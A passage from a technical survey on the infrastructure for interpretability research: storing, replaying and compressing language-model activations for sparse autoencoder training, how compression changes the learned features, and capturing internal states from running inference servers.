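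The engineers replaced this with a shuffle in several passes. In the first pass, each job reads a different part of the data, shuffles it and splits it into, say, 100 files. Together, the jobs' first files hold the first hundredth of the final order, their second files hold the next hundredth, and so on. Later passes only have to shuffle within each hundredth. With 100 GB of memory per job and 100 files, two passes can shuffle 10 TB and three can shuffle a petabyte. The 100 TB data set needs three passes, or about 600 TB of reading and writing.

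Gemma Scope used a simpler method, shuffling activations in groups of about a million. If each text is about 1,000 tokens long, a group covers about 1,000 texts, and a batch of 4,096 activations has around four from each text. Lieberum and colleagues suspected that a perfect shuffle would help little, but they didn't test this systematically.

### Llama Scope's buffer

Llama Scope also mixes activations in limited groups, but it never writes them to disk. The language model and the autoencoder run in the same job and share a buffer in memory. The model processes text until the buffer is full, and the autoencoder then trains on the buffered activations in random order. When it has used half of them, training pauses while the model processes new text to refill the buffer. The job shuffles the remaining and new activations together, and training resumes.

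Suppose the buffer holds a million activations, which take up 8.2 GB at 2 bytes a number. At first, these come from about 1,000 documents of 1,024 tokens each, and the autoencoder uses half a million activations, or 122 batches of 4,096, before each refill. Each of these documents contributes about 512 of its activations in the first round, 256 in the second and 128 in the third. After five rounds and 610 batches, about 32 of its activations remain in the buffer. Keeping half the activations at each refill therefore spreads a document over far more batches than emptying the buffer would.

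When training uses several GPUs, each GPU holds a full copy of the language model and its own buffer of activations. The autoencoder is harder to fit because its weights, gradients and optimizer state take up a lot of memory, so tensor parallelism splits it across the GPUs. At each step, the GPUs combine activations from their separate buffers into one batch.

According to He and colleagues, this makes it possible to train an autoencoder for an 8-billion-weight model on a single A100, a GPU from 2020. They estimate that storing the activations first would require about 2 TB of disk space and a read speed of at least 500 MB a second. Even at 2 bytes a number, 2 TB holds only about 240 million activations of this size. Storing 8 billion of them, the number Gemma Scope stored, would take 66 TB, so this could save much more disk space than they estimate.

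The disadvantage of regenerating activations is that running the language model takes most of the computation. A forward pass through the small Llama model takes about 16 billion operations per token, while training an autoencoder takes about 1.6 billion with 32,000 features and about 6.4 billion with 128,000. Llama Scope has autoencoders of both widths at 128 positions in the model, and He and colleagues acknowledge that training them separately means generating the same activations more than once. Training both widths from one buffer would avoid this, but both autoencoders would have to fit in memory, and the researchers would need to choose all the settings before starting.

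### When storing costs less

Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than regenerating them once. They expected this to hold in general, but listed three conditions that would favour regeneration: a hard limit on disk space, disks that are too slow, and knowing in advance exactly which autoencoders to train.

The third condition matters because one forward pass produces the activations for every layer. A team that knew all its settings in advance could send those activations to hundreds of training jobs at once without storing them. But all the jobs would have to run at the same pace, and a researcher who later wanted a different λ would have to run the model again. Lieberum and colleagues valued being able to change the sparsity and retrain autoencoders at any time.

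They don't give the prices behind their estimate, but current public prices allow a rough check. Google Cloud's *Cloud Storage pricing* lists standard storage at $0.000027397 per GiB per hour, or about $0.02 per GiB per month. The updated version of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists Amazon's price for reserved blocks of H100s as $5.97 per GPU per hour.

Let P be the cost of generating the activations once, S the cost of storing them for a day, and R the number of times a project will use them. Storing for T days costs P + S × T, while regenerating for every use costs R × P. The two are equal when

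T = (R − 1) × P/S

Storing 8 billion activations from one site and layer of the 9-billion-weight Gemma model costs $70 a day. A forward pass takes about 18 billion operations per token, so generating these activations takes 100 GPU-hours at 400 trillion operations a second, or about $600. Each use of the stored activations after the first saves that $600, enough to pay for 8.5 days of storage.

The second example uses measurements from Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, which describes collecting 3 billion activations from one layer of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion weights. This took six hours on 80 GPUs, and the compressed activations occupied about 33 TB. If each GPU cost as much as an H100, generating the activations would cost $2,870 and storing them would cost $20 a day.

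| Total uses | Days of storage before regeneration is cheaper, Gemma 2 9B | Same, Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 9 | 142 |
| 5 | 34 | 567 |
| 10 | 77 | 1,276 |
| 20 | 162 | 2,694 |

Storing activations is much more attractive for the larger model. Its activations take up slightly less space per token than Gemma's, partly because of the compression, but each one took about 13 times as much GPU time to generate. In general, the space an activation takes up depends on the model's width, and the compute needed to generate it depends on how many weights the model uses for each token. That number usually grows much faster than the width as models get larger.

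At these prices, the Gemma Scope estimate doesn't hold. Storing the activations for ten days costs about $700, slightly more than regenerating them, and storing them for 100 days costs nearly twelve times as much as regenerating them. But Google doesn't pay its own list price for disks, and the software that generates activations may be much slower than the calculation assumes. Goodfire reports that a more naive approach on the same hardware would have taken closer to a week than six hours, which would make regeneration almost 30 times as expensive. The estimate may well have been right for Google in 2024, but outside researchers should repeat the calculation.

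Storing the activations was still reasonable for a project like this. Gemma Scope released over 2,000 autoencoders trained at about 210 combinations of model, site and layer, or nearly ten per combination. Even at public prices, using stored activations ten times justifies keeping them for up to 77 days, and this count excludes the team's unreleased test runs.

All the times in the table are proportional to the price of computing. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026) gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour, so the first Gemma figure could be from 3 to 17 days. Prices also change quickly, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports a 40% rise in H100 rents. More expensive storage would shorten the times, since the table includes only basic storage. Google Cloud's faster cache costs 4.5 times as much, and a researcher whose disks can't supply a gigabyte a second may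 have to pay for something like it.

Storing activations also remains practical for smaller comparisons. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) used a billion tokens to compare five types of sparse autoencoder on one layer of a 9-billion-weight Qwen model. Storing one vector for each token takes 8.2 TB at 2 bytes a number. According to *How Small Can We Go?* (2026), the popular SAELens library stores 4 bytes a number by default, and it isn't obvious how far researchers can compress activations without changing the features an autoencoder learns.

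### Training a network larger than the model

A sparse autoencoder usually takes less computation than the language model whose activations it is trained on, but some related networks take much more. A transcoder predicts the output of a layer's feed-forward part from that part's input, again using only a few features at a time. In a cross-layer transcoder, features from one layer also help predict the outputs of all later layers. This avoids near-copies of the same feature in many layers, but it requires a very large number of weights and, during training, activations from every layer.

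*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents an open library for training these networks, which can either read activations from a stored cache or generate them during training. In the paper's tests, reading from a cache was the fastest way to load activations. Writing the cache took extra time, but several machines could share that work, and caching became faster overall once training had reused the activations enough times.

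Llama Scope recommends generating activations on the fly when disk space is short, or for quick experiments with different designs and settings. This seems to conflict with Gemma Scope, which stored activations partly so that the team could vary the settings. The difference is probably due to the length of the experiments. A short trial on a small amount of text ends before the cache has saved as much time as it took to write, while dozens of full-length runs on the same text save many times that amount.

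The main demonstration was a cross-layer transcoder for a Llama model with about a billion weights and 16 layers. The transcoder had 65,536 features per layer, and training it on 300 million tokens took 17 hours on eight H100s. Compression reduced the cache from about 20 TB to about 4 TB.

For a single run like this, caching can save very little computation. The transcoder has about 20 billion weights, about 16 times as many as the language model. Generating activations for all 300 million tokens once would take about half a GPU-hour at 400 trillion operations a second, compared with 136 GPU-hours for the whole run. Even at a tenth of that speed, generating them would take only 4% of the total. Caching can save a much larger share of the computation for a narrow autoencoder on a large model, where the forward passes take most of the time.

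### Replaying a smaller set

Gemma Scope and Llama Scope both trained their autoencoders on a steady supply of new activations. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, 2026) tests whether an autoencoder can learn just as well from several passes over a smaller set.

They trained 96 autoencoders on the residual stream after layer 15 of the small Llama model. The autoencoders had four widths, from about 16,000 to 128,000 features, and trained on 128 million, 640 million or 1.28 billion activations, counting repeats. For each combination of width and total, they varied the number of unique activations, from using each activation once to going through a smaller set 128 times. They measured quality on a million separate tokens by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for a copy no better than the average activation.

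Very small sets worked badly. For the narrowest autoencoder and the smallest total, a million activations repeated 128 times gave an explained variance of 0.580, compared with 0.639 for new activations throughout. But quality improved quickly as the set grew and then levelled off. The table shows the smallest set that came within 0.005 of the best result when the total was 1.28 billion:

| Features | Best explained variance | Unique activations | Times through the set | Storage |
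|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20 million | 64 | 0.16 TB |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40 million | 32 | 0.33 TB |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80 million | 16 | 0.66 TB |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160 million | 8 | 1.3 TB |

Storing all 1.28 billion activations would take 10.5 TB. Doubling the number of features roughly doubled the number of unique activations needed. For the three narrower widths, increasing the total from 640 million to 1.28 billion didn't change how many unique activations were needed, so longer training mostly meant more repetition.

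Training repeatedly on the same set of activations helps an autoencoder fit the features in that set, but it can't add missing ones. If a feature occurs with probability p in each activation, and the activations are independent, it is missing from a set of U activations with probability (1 − p)^U. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has about a one-in-seven chance of being absent from a set of 20 million, but is almost certain to appear in a set of 160 million.

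Koriagin and colleagues summarise the value of repetition with a formula for the equivalent number of new activations:

N_eff = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))]

Here R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* describes how quickly repeats become less useful. The fitted R* is about 24 for the narrowest autoencoder and 8 for the widest. These values assume the number of features is counted in thousands, the only unit that fits the reported results. For the narrowest autoencoder, going through 20 million activations 64 times is equivalent to using about 465 million new ones, and more repeats could not raise that above 500 million.

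To test the formula, the researchers fitted it to the smallest and largest totals and predicted the results for the middle one. The typical error was 0.003 in explained variance, below the 0.005 they had allowed when choosing a set. They also predicted the widest autoencoder's results from the other three. These predictions were good for the largest total, but worse when the widest autoencoder had less training.

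The levelling-off also appeared in an early and a late layer of the Llama model, in three Qwen models, and with the type of threshold that Gemma Scope uses. The number of activations needed depended on the text and the standard of quality. At 32,000 features and a total of 640 million activations, 40 million were enough for general web text and for Python code, but mathematical text needed 80 million. Halving the permitted loss in explained variance doubled the number needed for Python.

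Explained variance may be too loose a standard for some research. A feature that occurs once in 10 million tokens has almost no effect on it, even if that feature is the one a researcher wants to study. Koriagin and colleagues also scored 24 of the autoencoders on how well another program could explain their features. These scores came close to their best only with two to four times as many unique activations as the explained-variance rule required, although the differences were small. They also measured whether specific features take over part of the role of more general ones, and this sometimes got worse with more unique activations.

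Each of the 96 results comes from a single training run, so the study doesn't show how much they would vary by chance. Its longest runs also used far fewer tokens than Gemma Scope's 4 to 16 billion, and its widest autoencoders had an eighth as many features as Gemma Scope's largest.

Koriagin and colleagues didn't measure running time, but they give a formula for the computation saved. For full forward passes through the small Llama model, the formula suggests that replaying a stored set, rather than generating new activations throughout, would cut total computation by a factor of 16 for the narrowest autoencoder and 2.7 for the widest. The reduction is smaller for the widest because it needs more unique activations and takes more computation to train.

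If the same pattern holds for Gemma 2, an autoencoder with 131,000 features would need about 160 million activations from one site. At 4 bytes per number, these would take up 2.3 TB instead of 115 TB. Generating them would take about two GPU-hours and cost $12, and storing them would cost $1.40 a day.

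## What survives when stored activations are compressed

Unlike replay, which saves space by keeping only a small set of activations, compression can keep them all and store each number in fewer bits. Storing 4 bits per number instead of 4 bytes would have shrunk Gemma Scope's 22.5 petabytes of activations to less than 3 petabytes.

MISTIQUE, a 2018 system for diagnosing neural networks, already did something similar. According to *Sampling for Deep Learning Model Diagnosis (Technical Report)* (2020), it saved space by quantizing activations and removing duplicates. More recently, Draye and colleagues stored activations at 8 bits per number, with a reconstruction error of 12.5%. That figure describes how far the decompressed numbers are from the originals. It doesn't tell a researcher whether an autoencoder trained on them would learn the same features, which is the question Abraham Yeung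 of Stanford University tested in *How Small Can We Go?*

### Two tests and their limits

Yeung ran GPT-2 Small on 20 million tokens of web text and saved the residual stream at layer 6. Each activation has 768 four-byte numbers, or 3,072 bytes, so the whole cache takes up 61 GB. He then made compressed copies of the cache and tested them in two ways.

The frozen test applies an autoencoder trained on the original cache to both the original and the compressed activations. A feature counts as intact if its values on the two correlate above 0.9. The retraining test trains a new autoencoder on the compressed activations. A feature of the original autoencoder counts as retained if some feature of the new one correlates with it above 0.9 on 500,000 other tokens. Both counts exclude the roughly 60% of features that are active on fewer than one token in a thousand.

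With fp16, a 16-bit format that keeps about three significant digits, all the features were intact in the frozen test, but only 60.6% were retained after retraining.

To interpret the 60.6%, Yeung measured an upper and a lower reference point. The random seed determines an autoencoder's starting weights and the order of its training data. Retraining with the same seed on identical bytes reproduced the autoencoder exactly, so the upper point is 100%. Retraining on the original cache with a different seed retained 23.0% of the features, which is the lower point. A compressed format that scores above 23.0% changes the features less than a new seed does.

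Even tiny changes to the data have a large effect on which features survive retraining. When Yeung changed one value in a million by the smallest step that a 32-bit number allows, roughly a ten-millionth of the value, only 70.5% of the features survived. Rounding the whole cache to fp16 is a change about 100 million times larger, yet it lowered survival by only ten more percentage points. Most of the loss under fp16 therefore can't be due to missing information.

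The more likely explanation is that training magnifies small differences, especially early on. Yeung made a very small change to a single batch and found that 64.7% of the features survived when it was the first batch, compared with 99.9% when it was a batch halfway through training. This was a single run, and the first batch also set some of the starting weights, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. If they are typical, regenerating activations on a different type of GPU could change many of the features an autoencoder learns, because the activations would differ in their last digits.

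### Features that depend on the seed

The low floor fits earlier work. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. Two autoencoders with 32,768 features each shared 42% of them on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and two with 131,000 features each shared 30% on Llama 3 8B.

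Even when nine autoencoders were trained on the Pythia model with different random seeds, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features had clear meanings, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Training the autoencoders longer increased the overlap between them, while giving them more features reduced it.

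In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. They matched features by decoder direction alone, which is a looser rule. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features often responded to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them harmed the autoencoder's reconstructions much less than removing stable features, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable ones.

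The unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of activation space. Two sets of directions can describe the same space without sharing any direction, just as a position on a map can be given as distances east and north or as distances north-east and north-west. Yeung checked whether a feature lost in retraining could be rebuilt from four features of the new autoencoder, and this worked for only 12 to 15% of the lost features. If a different choice of directions explains the rest, it usually involves more than four features at a time.

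Percentages from these studies aren't comparable because they depend heavily on the matching rule. In Yeung's study, lowering the correlation required for a match from 0.9 to 0.7 raises the floor from 23.0% to 59.4%. A floor is useful only for judging results obtained with the same model, training settings and matching rule.

### Results for GPT-2

| Stored format | Bytes per token | Features intact, frozen test | Features retained, retraining test |
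|---|---|---|---|
| Original, same seed | 3,072 | 100% | 100% |
| fp16 | 1,536 | 100% | 60.6% |
| 8-bit, standardised and rotated | 772 | 100% | 53.8% |
| 8-bit, one scale per token | 772 | 100% | 46.6% |
| 4-bit, standardised and rotated | 388 | 100% | 37.7% |
| Original, new seed | 3,072 | no change to the data | 23.0% |
| 4-bit, one scale per token | 388 | 36.7% | 15.6% |
| 256 principal components | 512 | 37.2% | 7.8% |
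| Random projection to 256 numbers | 512 | 4.6% | 2.8% |

Standardising subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, where a channel is one of the 768 coordinates. Rotation then mixes the channels. With standardisation alone, the 4-bit format retained 38.0%, which was not detectably different from the result with both steps.

Principal components and random projection did worst, although they used more space than the 4-bit formats. Both keep only 256 of the 768 directions. Random projection worked much better for influence scores because those depend only on the dot products between gradients, whereas an autoencoder has to recover the directions.

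The compressed formats have an advantage in this table because their autoencoders used the same seed as the original. Yeung also trained some with a different seed, which is closer to what a researcher starting from scratch would do. With a different seed, the standardised and rotated 4-bit cache retained 23.5% of the original features and the 8-bit one 24.5%, about the same as when only the seed changed and the activations were not compressed. The 4-bit format with one scale per token retained only 14.2%. Standardised and rotated 4-bit compression therefore seems to add no change beyond that caused by a new seed.

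The features that survived were mostly the reproducible ones. Of the 774 features that appeared with all three of Yeung's seeds, the standardised and rotated 4-bit format retained 88.8%, compared with 58.9% for one scale per token. Yeung also removed 300 features from GPT-2's residual stream, one at a time, and recorded how the model's predictions changed. For 38.7% of these features, removing the best match from an autoencoder trained on the standardised 4-bit cache had nearly the same effect. That share was about 23% for a new seed and 12.7% for one scale per token.

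### When a few channels are very large

A 4-bit symmetric format has seven steps on each side of zero. Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, give the usual rule for choosing the step size s for an activation h. Without any clipping, it is

s = max|h_j| / 7

and the program rounds every value to the nearest multiple of s.

Suppose a token's activation has four channels, with values 70, 3, −2 and 4. The step size is 10, so any value between −5 and 5 rounds to zero, and only the first channel survives. Suppose also that, over the whole cache, the channels have means of 68, 0, 0 and 1, and each has a standard deviation of 2. The standardised values are then 1, 1.5, −1 and 1.5, and the step size is 1.5/7, or about 0.21.

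| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Channel 3 | Channel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original value | 70 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Recovered with one scale per token | 70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standardised value | 1 | 1.5 | −1 | 1.5 |
| Stored number of steps | 5 | 7 | −5 | 7 |
| Recovered after standardising | 70.14 | 3 | −2.14 | 4 |

Both versions use 4 bits per value plus one scale per token. Standardising also requires a mean and standard deviation for each channel, but the whole cache shares these, and for GPT-2 they take up about 6 KB. In Yeung's cache, standardising reduced the average size of the error from 46% to 10% of the activation's size.

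A general-purpose compression program then shrank the unstandardised 4-bit cache from 388 to 146 bytes per token, but the standardised one only to 304, probably because so many of the unstandardised values were zero. The extra saving comes from information already lost in the 4-bit format.

Rounding to zero can also do more harm than other errors of the same size. Sathyanarayanan and Xu quantized activations while models were running, so the errors affected the output. Without rotation, the rounding removed many small values at once and damaged the models' ability to retrieve information from their prompts far more than random noise of the same size, which shifts each value a little.

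CLT-Forge uses 8 bits per number but only one scale per layer, so channels with very large values could cause the same problem. If Draye and colleagues measured their 12.5% error the way Yeung did, it is larger than the error of his standardised 4-bit format, which takes half the space.

### A larger model and longer training

Yeung repeated the main tests at two layers of Pythia-1.4B, which has about 11 times as many weights as GPT-2 Small. The formats ranked in the same order as in GPT-2 Small, but the percentages were lower. A new seed retained 15.7% of the features at layer 8 and 18.4% at layer 16. Standardised and rotated 4-bit storage retained about 26% at both layers, while 4-bit storage with one scale per token retained 2.8% at layer 8 and 0.8% at layer 16.

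The GPT-2 autoencoders in the main tests trained on 33 million activations, counting repeats. With ten times as much training, the floor set by agreement between different seeds rose from 23.0% to 42.3%. The standardised and rotated 4-bit format rose to 46.3%, so its lead over a new seed shrank from about 15 percentage points to four. The format with one scale per token rose only from 15.6% to 16.5%, so more training didn't make up for the information missing from it.

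Yeung found no measurable benefit from using the space saved by compression to train on more text. The test compared 20 million tokens in fp16 with 79 million in standardised 4-bit storage, which take up the same space, using three times the original amount of training. Autoencoders trained on either set shared 32.6% of their features with others trained on uncompressed activations. Compression also hardly shortened training. With the fastest software for each format, the 4-bit version ran at most 1.09 times as fast as the uncompressed one.

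The precision used to run the language model also affects which features are retained. Llama Scope generated its activations in bf16, a 16-bit format with fewer significant digits than fp16. Running GPT-2 in bf16 retained about 50% of the features that Yeung had obtained from a 32-bit run, slightly less than when activations were standardised, rotated and stored in 8 bits. The gap almost disappeared with three times as much training.

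One author did this work on two small models and tested only the residual stream. His longest runs used 328 million activations, compared with at least 4 billion for each Gemma Scope autoencoder. The detailed ranking also holds only for autoencoders that keep a fixed number of features per token. For autoencoders with learned thresholds, the type used in Gemma Scope, fp16 retained 26.4% of features and a new seed retained about 24%, which is too small a gap to rank the formats in between. The most secure result is that 4-bit storage with one scale per token fails, because it scored below a new seed in every comparison of whole autoencoders.

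### Measures that miss the damage

Researchers often judge an autoencoder by how well it reconstructs activations. In Yeung's tests, unexplained variance was 13.55% with fp16 storage and 13.59% with standardised and rotated 4-bit storage, but the share of retained features fell from 60.6% to 37.7%. Many different sets of features can reconstruct the same activations equally well. The reconstruction error rises noticeably only when a format removes much of the data. For example, it was 19.7% with 4-bit storage that used one scale per token.

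The frozen test misses the change for another reason. Its features are fixed, so a small error in an activation usually causes only a small error in a feature's value, and the correlation stays close to 1. The test can't detect how the same error would have altered training. It ranks the formats in nearly the right order, but so does measuring the distance between the original and compressed activations, and neither shows how many features will change. For example, standardised and rotated 8-bit storage averaged a correlation of 0.999 in the frozen test at all three sites, but retained 54% of features in GPT-2 and 38% at layer 16 of Pythia.

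The frozen test is the right one for someone who only wants to run an existing autoencoder on saved activations, and even 4-bit storage passes it if each channel is standardised first.

In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) quantized a language model's weights instead of a cache, which changed the activations the model produced. Duan then used a frozen autoencoder to compare each feature before and after, keeping running sums instead of every value. With 16,384 features and 500,000 tokens, saving all the values from both versions would take about 66 GB, while the sums for a correlation need less than 1 MB.

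On Gemma 2 2B, 99.1% of the active features survived at 8 bits per weight, 81.3% at 7 bits, 51.3% at 6 and 12.4% at 4. Strongly active features survived best. At 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter.

Duan also measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. At 7 bits, perplexity improved by 5.6%, even though almost a fifth of the features had changed. This improvement is weak evidence because something in the set-up may have been wrong. The unquantized model had a perplexity of 459 in the main test and 46 in a second test with more context, both very high for this model. On Pythia-70M, perplexity got worse with each reduction in precision.

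Sathyanarayanan and Xu found that perplexity usually ranked quantization methods correctly but understated the loss of factual accuracy. In 33 of 34 comparisons, the method with the larger rise in perplexity also lost more accuracy on factual questions. But when perplexity rose by 6 to 16%, accuracy fell by 10 to 23%, mostly on little-known facts.

Features found in a full-precision model may behave differently in its quantized version, even if the two score equally well on ordinary tests. An analyst who regenerates activations to study a deployed quantized model should therefore use the same quantized weights.

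### Error-bounded compression in simulations

Simulation scientists have compressors that guarantee a maximum error for every value. *TopoSZp* (2026) describes three of the best known. SZ predicts each value from others and stores a rounded correction. ZFP encodes small blocks of values bit by bit. MGARD splits the data into a coarse version and successive layers of detail.

For example, suppose the error limit is 0.1, SZ predicts a temperature of 20.0, and the true value is 20.37. SZ corrects its predictions in steps of 0.2, twice the limit, so it stores the number 2 and later recovers 20.4, an error of 0.03. A good prediction needs only a small correction, which takes little space.

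Limiting the error in each value doesn't always limit the error in a later calculation. The average of many values stays within the same limit, but a small difference between two values can change sign. If neighbouring cells have temperatures of 20.00 and 20.02 and the limit is 0.05, the recovered difference could be anything from −0.08 to 0.12, so heat could appear to flow the wrong way. In a combustion simulation, errors of that size can create or remove small peaks, which would change the merge tree that scientists use to identify burning regions. *TopoSZp* reports that existing error-bounded compressors don't preserve such structures.

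Scientists call the results of these later calculations quantities of interest. One way to protect them is to compute them from both the original and the compressed data, and adjust the error limit until the results agree closely enough. *FRaZ* (2020) describes users choosing the limit for this purpose. Another way is to derive the limit from the error allowed in the result. For example, a temperature difference will be correct to within 0.01 if each of the two temperatures is correct to within 0.005. *Error-controlled Progressive Retrieval of Scientific Data under Derivable Quantities of Interest* (2024) describes a version of SZ that derives its limits this way. It also describes compressors that preserve particular structures, such as critical points, but do not extend to other quantities. For linear quantities, such as averages and differences, *Scalable Hybrid Learning Techniques for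 Scientific Data Compression* (2022) names MGARD as the leading method with a guaranteed error limit.

All of these methods require knowing what someone will calculate from the data. Cappello, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Lossy Compression of Scientific Data*, explain why this is difficult in climate research. Large institutes run the simulations and publish the output, often without knowing how others will analyse it. Hundreds of variables may each need different compression settings, and general measures such as mean squared error miss many of the distortions that could matter.

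Climate researchers therefore use a range of tests. One software package compares correlations, standard deviations and seasonal patterns before and after compression. It can also convert both versions to 256-shade images and measure how similar they look. Its Kolmogorov–Smirnov test checks whether the values still have the same distribution, but Cappello and colleagues warn that this test can be both too sensitive and not sensitive enough.

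Testing activations on several later uses follows the same principle, but it seems impossible to derive an error limit from whether retraining produces the same features. When Yeung changed only 77 of the cache's 15 billion values, each by the smallest possible step, about 30% of the features were still lost after retraining. For autoencoders trained like his, only an exact copy would guarantee the same features, so he compared the effect of compression with the effect of changing the random seed.

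### Probes, steering and sampling

Yeung tested two simpler uses of stored activations, training linear probes to recognise positive film reviews and to identify the topics of news articles. As a baseline, he measured how much the probes' directions changed when he trained them on different samples of uncompressed data. With standardised and rotated 4-bit storage, the directions changed less than this baseline, and accuracy changed by about 0.1 percentage points or less. With one scale per token, accuracy fell by about six percentage points on both tasks.

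Two formats gave mixed results. With 256 principal components, accuracy fell by only 0.5 points on film reviews, within the normal variation between samples, but by 1.6 points on news articles, well outside it. The probes' directions changed a great deal on both tasks, even though accuracy on film reviews barely fell. Another 4-bit format, which keeps the 16 largest channels in fp16, retained 37.6% of the autoencoder's features but narrowly failed the check on the film-review probe's direction.

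Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its residual stream. Yeung computed each vector as the difference between the average activations of two groups of texts, and compared its effect with that of vectors from separate halves of the original data. Fp16 and the standardised and rotated 8-bit and 4-bit formats passed this test, while 4-bit storage with one scale per token failed. Principal components passed on average but failed 51 of 400 comparisons on news articles under a stricter standard. In the retraining test, principal components had done far worse than a new seed, so a format that is good enough for steering may be unsuitable for training an autoencoder.

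Researchers can also store activations for only some of the tokens, with or without compression. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with autoencoders trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, the autoencoders trained on 5 million reconstructed activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million, and the 25 and 50 million samples narrowed the gap further. But only 2% of the features learned from 5 million activations closely matched features learned from the full data, compared with 29% for 50 million.

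Missing data may not explain all of that difference, because seeds alone can change many features. The training times are also unclear, because Ghosh and colleagues state that all the runs took the same number of steps and that each activation was used only once, which can't both be true if the batches were the same size. Shorter training could also have reduced the agreement. In another test, they chose activations that were far apart instead of sampling at random. The copies were less faithful, but a language model could usually describe the features better.

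The table combines these results. The first four result columns are from GPT-2. The last is for a random tenth of the tokens, with Ghosh and colleagues' Gemma results where available. "Standardised 4-bit" includes rotation. Entries marked "inferred" follow from how the format works, and the others are measurements.

| Later use | fp16 | Standardised 4-bit | 4-bit, one scale per token | 256 principal components | One token in ten |
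|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run an existing autoencoder | Yes | Yes | Most features damaged | Most features damaged | Yes, on the kept tokens (inferred) |
| Train an autoencoder that copies well | Yes | Yes | Worse | Much worse | Nearly as well |
| Learn the same features again | More than a new seed | More than a new seed | Fewer than a new seed | Fewer than a new seed | 29% closely matched |
| Train an accurate probe | Yes | Yes | No | On one task of two | Yes, for common properties (inferred) |
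| Find the same probe direction | Yes | Yes | No | No | Roughly (inferred) |
| Compute a steering vector | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, on average | Yes, for common properties (inferred) |
| Compute means and covariances | Yes (inferred) | Approximately (inferred) | Only for large channels (inferred) | Only within the kept directions (inferred) | Approximately (inferred) |
| Examine one particular token | Yes (inferred) | Approximately (inferred) | Only its large values (inferred) | Partly (inferred) | One chance in ten (inferred) |

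Anyone who also saves the text, at 2 bytes per GPT-2 token, can reverse many of these losses by regenerating the activations.

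## Copying internal states out of a running inference server

Regenerating activations later doesn't work if the operator has deleted the text, or if a monitor has to stop a harmful answer while the model is still writing it. In both cases, the operator has to capture the activations while the server is answering requests.

Capturing a model's internal states can slow it down a lot. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) describes recording the residual stream of open models as they worked through problems. Saving these states required more resources than ordinary text generation. The collection took weeks to months and produced about 3 TB of files.

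Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) present DMI-Lib in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*. This University of Maryland library copies internal states out of a running model with much less delay. It works with Hugging Face Transformers, a popular library for running open models, and vLLM, an open-source engine that serves them to many users at once.

### Why hooks slow a server

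A forward pass runs as a long series of kernels, which are small programs on the GPU. When a model generates text one token at a time, most kernels finish quickly. *Foundry* (2026) explains that launching them one by one from the CPU can then take a significant share of the total time. Suppose a step has 1,000 kernels that run for 4 microseconds each, and the CPU needs 6 microseconds to launch each one. The step takes 6 milliseconds, although the GPU has only 4 milliseconds of work.

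A CUDA graph avoids this delay. The server records all the launches once and later replays them with a single command. According to *DeltaServe* (2026), servers can often record a complete generation step this way, but only parts of prompt processing, because prompts vary in length.

Most open models run on PyTorch, a programming framework whose standard hooks are Python functions. A CUDA graph contains only GPU work, so replaying it doesn't call the hooks. To use them, the server has to go back to launching kernels one by one, which is slower. A hook that copies its tensor to host memory usually adds a second delay, because the next layer can't start until the copy has finished.

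Yu and colleagues measured the two delays separately on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, running in Hugging Face Transformers. The table shows the extra time to process 64 prompts of 128 tokens each and the extra time for one later generation step.

| Method | Main cause of delay | Prompt processing | Generation step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DMI-Lib | Small amounts of both | 1.4% | 5.1% |
| DMI-Lib using Python callbacks | Lost CUDA graph | 22% | 64% |
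| Hugging Face's built-in output | Waiting for copies | 106% | 11% |
| PyTorch hooks | Both | 114% | 117% |

Waiting for copies slowed inference most during prompt processing, which produces a lot of data at once, while losing the CUDA graph mainly slowed generation.

### From the GPU to the database

Suppose a server running the small Llama model has three requests in progress. Request A has just arrived with a three-token prompt, while B and C are each generating their next token. The server processes all five tokens together, so the residual stream after layer 10 is a table with five rows of 4,096 numbers, or 41 KB.

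DMI-Lib's capture operator, called a HookPoint, copies this table to another place in GPU memory. A developer can put a HookPoint anywhere in the model with two lines of code, including in the middle of a layer, where standard PyTorch hooks can't reach. The copying runs as a GPU kernel, so the CUDA graph records it and every replay repeats it.

The copy goes into a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory that the program fills from start to end, then fills again from the start, overwriting data that have already left. DMI-Lib reserves this block in advance, so the server can reuse the original table's memory at once, and the captured data can't spread into the space it needs for keys and values. When the copy is complete, the GPU writes a 64-byte note of its position and length to memory that the CPU can check with little overhead.

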